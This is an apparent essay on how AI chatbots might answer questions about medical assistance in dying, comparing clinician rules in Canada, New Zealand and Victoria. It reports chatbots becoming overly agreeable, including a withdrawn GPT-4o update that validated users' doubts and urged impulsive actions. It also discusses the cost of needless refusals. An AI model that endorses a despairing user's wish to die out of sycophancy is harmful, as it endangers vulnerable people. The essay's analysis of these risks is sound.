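Delay is the easiest harm to show. Health Canada recorded 4,017 people in 2024 who requested MAID and died of another cause before receiving it. The figure shows that people can die during a delay, but it doesn't measure harm from missing information, because some would have died first however quickly the process moved and others may have been in no hurry. A five-year review of Victoria's law found that resistance among practitioners and unclear guidance could delay or block access, according to The Nightly's *Victoria moves to bin assisted dying 'gag' on doctors*. That finding is about doctors and hospitals, and a patient can get around an unhelpful chatbot more easily.

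There is even less evidence that refusals cause distress. A social worker's experience and a few remarks from users make it plausible that a refusal feels like rejection. A 2014 review of 13 studies found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers or clinicians had asked about suicide. This supports asking the user who is tired of living whether they are thinking about suicide. But the review didn't cover explaining how to apply for an assisted death, which is a different act from asking about suicide.

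Critics of refusal also warn that people will turn to worse sources. The woman in Toronto would probably go next to Health Canada's website, which is better than a chatbot, but a person in despair might find a forum where strangers encourage suicide, like the one Ofcom fined. That would be a grave harm, but nobody appears to have tracked whether people go to such forums after a chatbot refuses them. Developers could partly find out by checking their own records, with proper privacy protections, to see whether refused users open the helpline link, reword the question or leave. Until somebody does, the prevention argument rests on guesses about how much harm a needless referral does and how much risk a full answer adds.

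### Rules for clinicians

Legislators have directly addressed only one effect, suggestion, by deciding whether clinicians may mention assisted dying to patients who haven't asked about it.

New Zealand's End of Life Choice Act, in force since November 2021, forbids health practitioners to raise assisted dying with a patient or suggest it, though they may answer a patient who asks. Victoria's original law has the same rule. Supporters of these bans fear that a patient will take a doctor's mention of assisted dying as advice, or as a sign that the doctor has given up on them. Opponents reply that patients can't ask about something they don't know exists, so a ban mainly disadvantages people with less education or weaker English.

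Victoria has now accepted much of the opponents' argument. Its parliament passed amendments on 18 November 2025, according to the Premier of Victoria's *A Vote For Compassion And Dignity As VAD Laws Pass* (2025). The state Department of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying* explains that from 19 April 2027, doctors, nurses, psychologists, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health practitioners may raise the subject while discussing end-of-life care options. The ban continues until then. From the same date, doctors and nurse practitioners who object to assisted dying may decline to discuss it, but if a patient asks, they must say that another practitioner may be able to help, and give the contact details of the state's care navigator service and the department's website. This reply will be close to the milder version of the prevention view, with the official number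 included.

Canadian guidance goes further. The Canadian Association of MAID Assessors and Providers advises that clinicians involved in planning a patient's care have a professional duty to mention MAID if the patient might qualify. Under a more cautious model practice standard that Health Canada published in 2023, a clinician with reasonable grounds to think that somebody may be eligible should first consider whether MAID fits that person's values and goals, and should mention it only if it does. Provincial regulators set the binding standards.

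These more permissive rules assume a clinician who knows the patient's diagnosis and can offer other care in the same conversation. An assistant may not know the diagnosis or be able to offer care. It would also be difficult for a developer to justify a threshold, such as a prognosis of six months, after which the assistant could raise the subject. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Suicide prevention and assisted dying* argues that it would be impossible to identify the moment in a terminal illness, whether at diagnosis or six days from death, when the state stops having a reason to protect the person's life.

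### The Veterans Affairs Canada case

In the summer of 2022, Global News reported that an employee of Veterans Affairs Canada had raised MAID with a veteran who hadn't asked about it. The veteran had contacted the department for help with post-traumatic stress disorder and a brain injury. The minister referred the matter to the police. The department's investigation, completed in March 2023, confirmed four such cases and attributed them all to one employee, who no longer worked there. Christine Gauthier, a veteran and former Paralympian, also told a parliamentary committee in December 2022 that a caseworker had offered her MAID while she was trying to get a wheelchair lift for her home.

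The employee had no part in assessing anyone for MAID, and the department had no role in providing it. Even an accurate description of the law would have been wrong in that conversation, because a man asking for help to live with his injuries could reasonably take it to mean that his country would rather he died. Disability-rights groups had warned of this, and the objection holds whether or not any of the veterans went on to apply.

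A chatbot could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the woman in Toronto asked about MAID in March, and the chatbot has saved that conversation. In April she asks how to get funding for a power wheelchair. If the chatbot added "You could also continue with your MAID application", it would be doing what the employee did. Many chatbots also end their replies by offering more help, and an offer to draft her written request would push her further than she had asked to go. The employee's habit affected at least four people, but a habit that a model learns in training affects everyone who writes something similar.

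### Persuasion and agreement

An assistant may also be better at persuading people than a caseworker. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared conversational AI with skilled people who had strong incentives to succeed. The AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

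The experiments didn't involve decisions about dying, and giving money to charity is a much smaller step than ending one's life. They also tested systems that were trying to persuade people, which an assistant answering a question about MAID shouldn't do. But the results make it hard to argue that users will discount what a machine tells them. An earlier study with the same lead researcher, published in 2025, found that AI was most persuasive about politics when it packed its replies with factual claims. A long, fluent list of facts about assisted dying could therefore influence a user even if it recommends nothing.

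An assistant is more likely to fail a despairing user by agreeing with them. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable, and later acknowledged that the model had been validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. That August, the company said its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Newer models handle such conversations better, but in Anthropic's tests they often failed to change course once an exchange had become too agreeable.

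Even rare lapses matter in long conversations. If each reply has a chance *e* of endorsing the user's belief that they would be better off dead, the chance of at least one endorsement in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an invented *e* of 1%, that is about 10% over 10 replies and 63% over 100. This calculation assumes the replies are independent, but in a real conversation the model's earlier replies are part of its input, so one endorsement probably makes another more likely.

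A doctor can also be too agreeable, but she sees other patients, goes home and must record her reasons for a colleague to read. An assistant may be the only one the user is talking to. If the man in Texas spends three hours explaining why nothing will ever help his pain, an assistant that only reflects his reasoning back to him will have helped him argue for his own death.

### What each view could accept about raising the subject

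All three views could accept a rule that an assistant never brings up assisted dying with someone who hasn't asked about it. Supporters of the prevention view already want this. Those who follow local law might apply the rules for local clinicians, which would mean staying silent in New Zealand but sometimes raising the subject in Canada. But the Canadian duty falls on clinicians who have reason to think that a particular patient qualifies, so an assistant that hasn't assessed anyone can stay silent without violating it.

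Supporters of equal information give up the most under this rule, because it favours people who already know what to ask. New Zealand's legislators were persuaded that being the first to mention death can itself influence someone, and supporters of equal information can accept the rule for the same reason. Under the rule, the assistant could tell the man in Texas about Switzerland only after he asked which other countries might accept him.

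The difficult case is a broad question. Suppose the woman in Toronto had asked only, "What are all my options for the end of my life?" She hasn't mentioned MAID, but a full answer includes it. Under the local-law and equal-information views, the assistant could name MAID once in a list with palliative care, hospice and the right to refuse treatment, and explain it further only if she asks. Supporters of the prevention view would rather the assistant describe the care and leave any discussion of MAID to her doctor. If she had asked what could help her breathe more comfortably at night, supporters of all three views would want the assistant to leave MAID out.

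### "Should I?"

None of the views would let the assistant answer yes, and doing so could break the law in Canada or England. No comparable law forbids it to say no, but the views differ on whether it should. Supporters of the prevention view would want it to say openly that it hopes the person will stay alive. Supporters of equal information would object to a company's product arguing a dying woman out of a lawful decision, especially if it argues better than most people do. Those who follow local law could let the assistant explore the question in Toronto much as a clinician would, and have it add a warning in Manchester about the risk to anyone who helps.

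They could still agree on most of the reply. The assistant would say that it can't make this decision for her and ask what has made her think about it now. Fear of choking, money worries and feeling like a burden call for different help, and the assistant can say what help exists without treating any of these worries as a good reason to die. It would encourage her to talk to a clinician and to someone she trusts. If she seemed to be in immediate danger, it would address her safety first.

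Developers could test whether the assistant just tells users what they want to hear. They would write pairs of messages describing the same illness and circumstances, with one user leaning towards applying and the other leaning against. If the assistant calls the reasons for applying strong in one conversation and weak in the other, it is only agreeing with each user. Developers should repeat the test fifty messages into a conversation, since one sentence of opinion was enough to reverse some older models' views on euthanasia.

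The question may also come from a relative. If a son asks how to support his mother's decision, the assistant can help him under the two views that allow procedural information, but under the prevention view it would refer both of them to her doctor. If he asks for a letter that will convince her to apply, the assistant should refuse under every view and in every country, because it would be helping him pressure her to die. A letter begging her not to apply is a harder case, though supporters of the prevention view would probably want the assistant to write it. Supporters of equal information might let it help him tell her that he loves her and wants more time, but not help him make her feel guilty for wanting to die.
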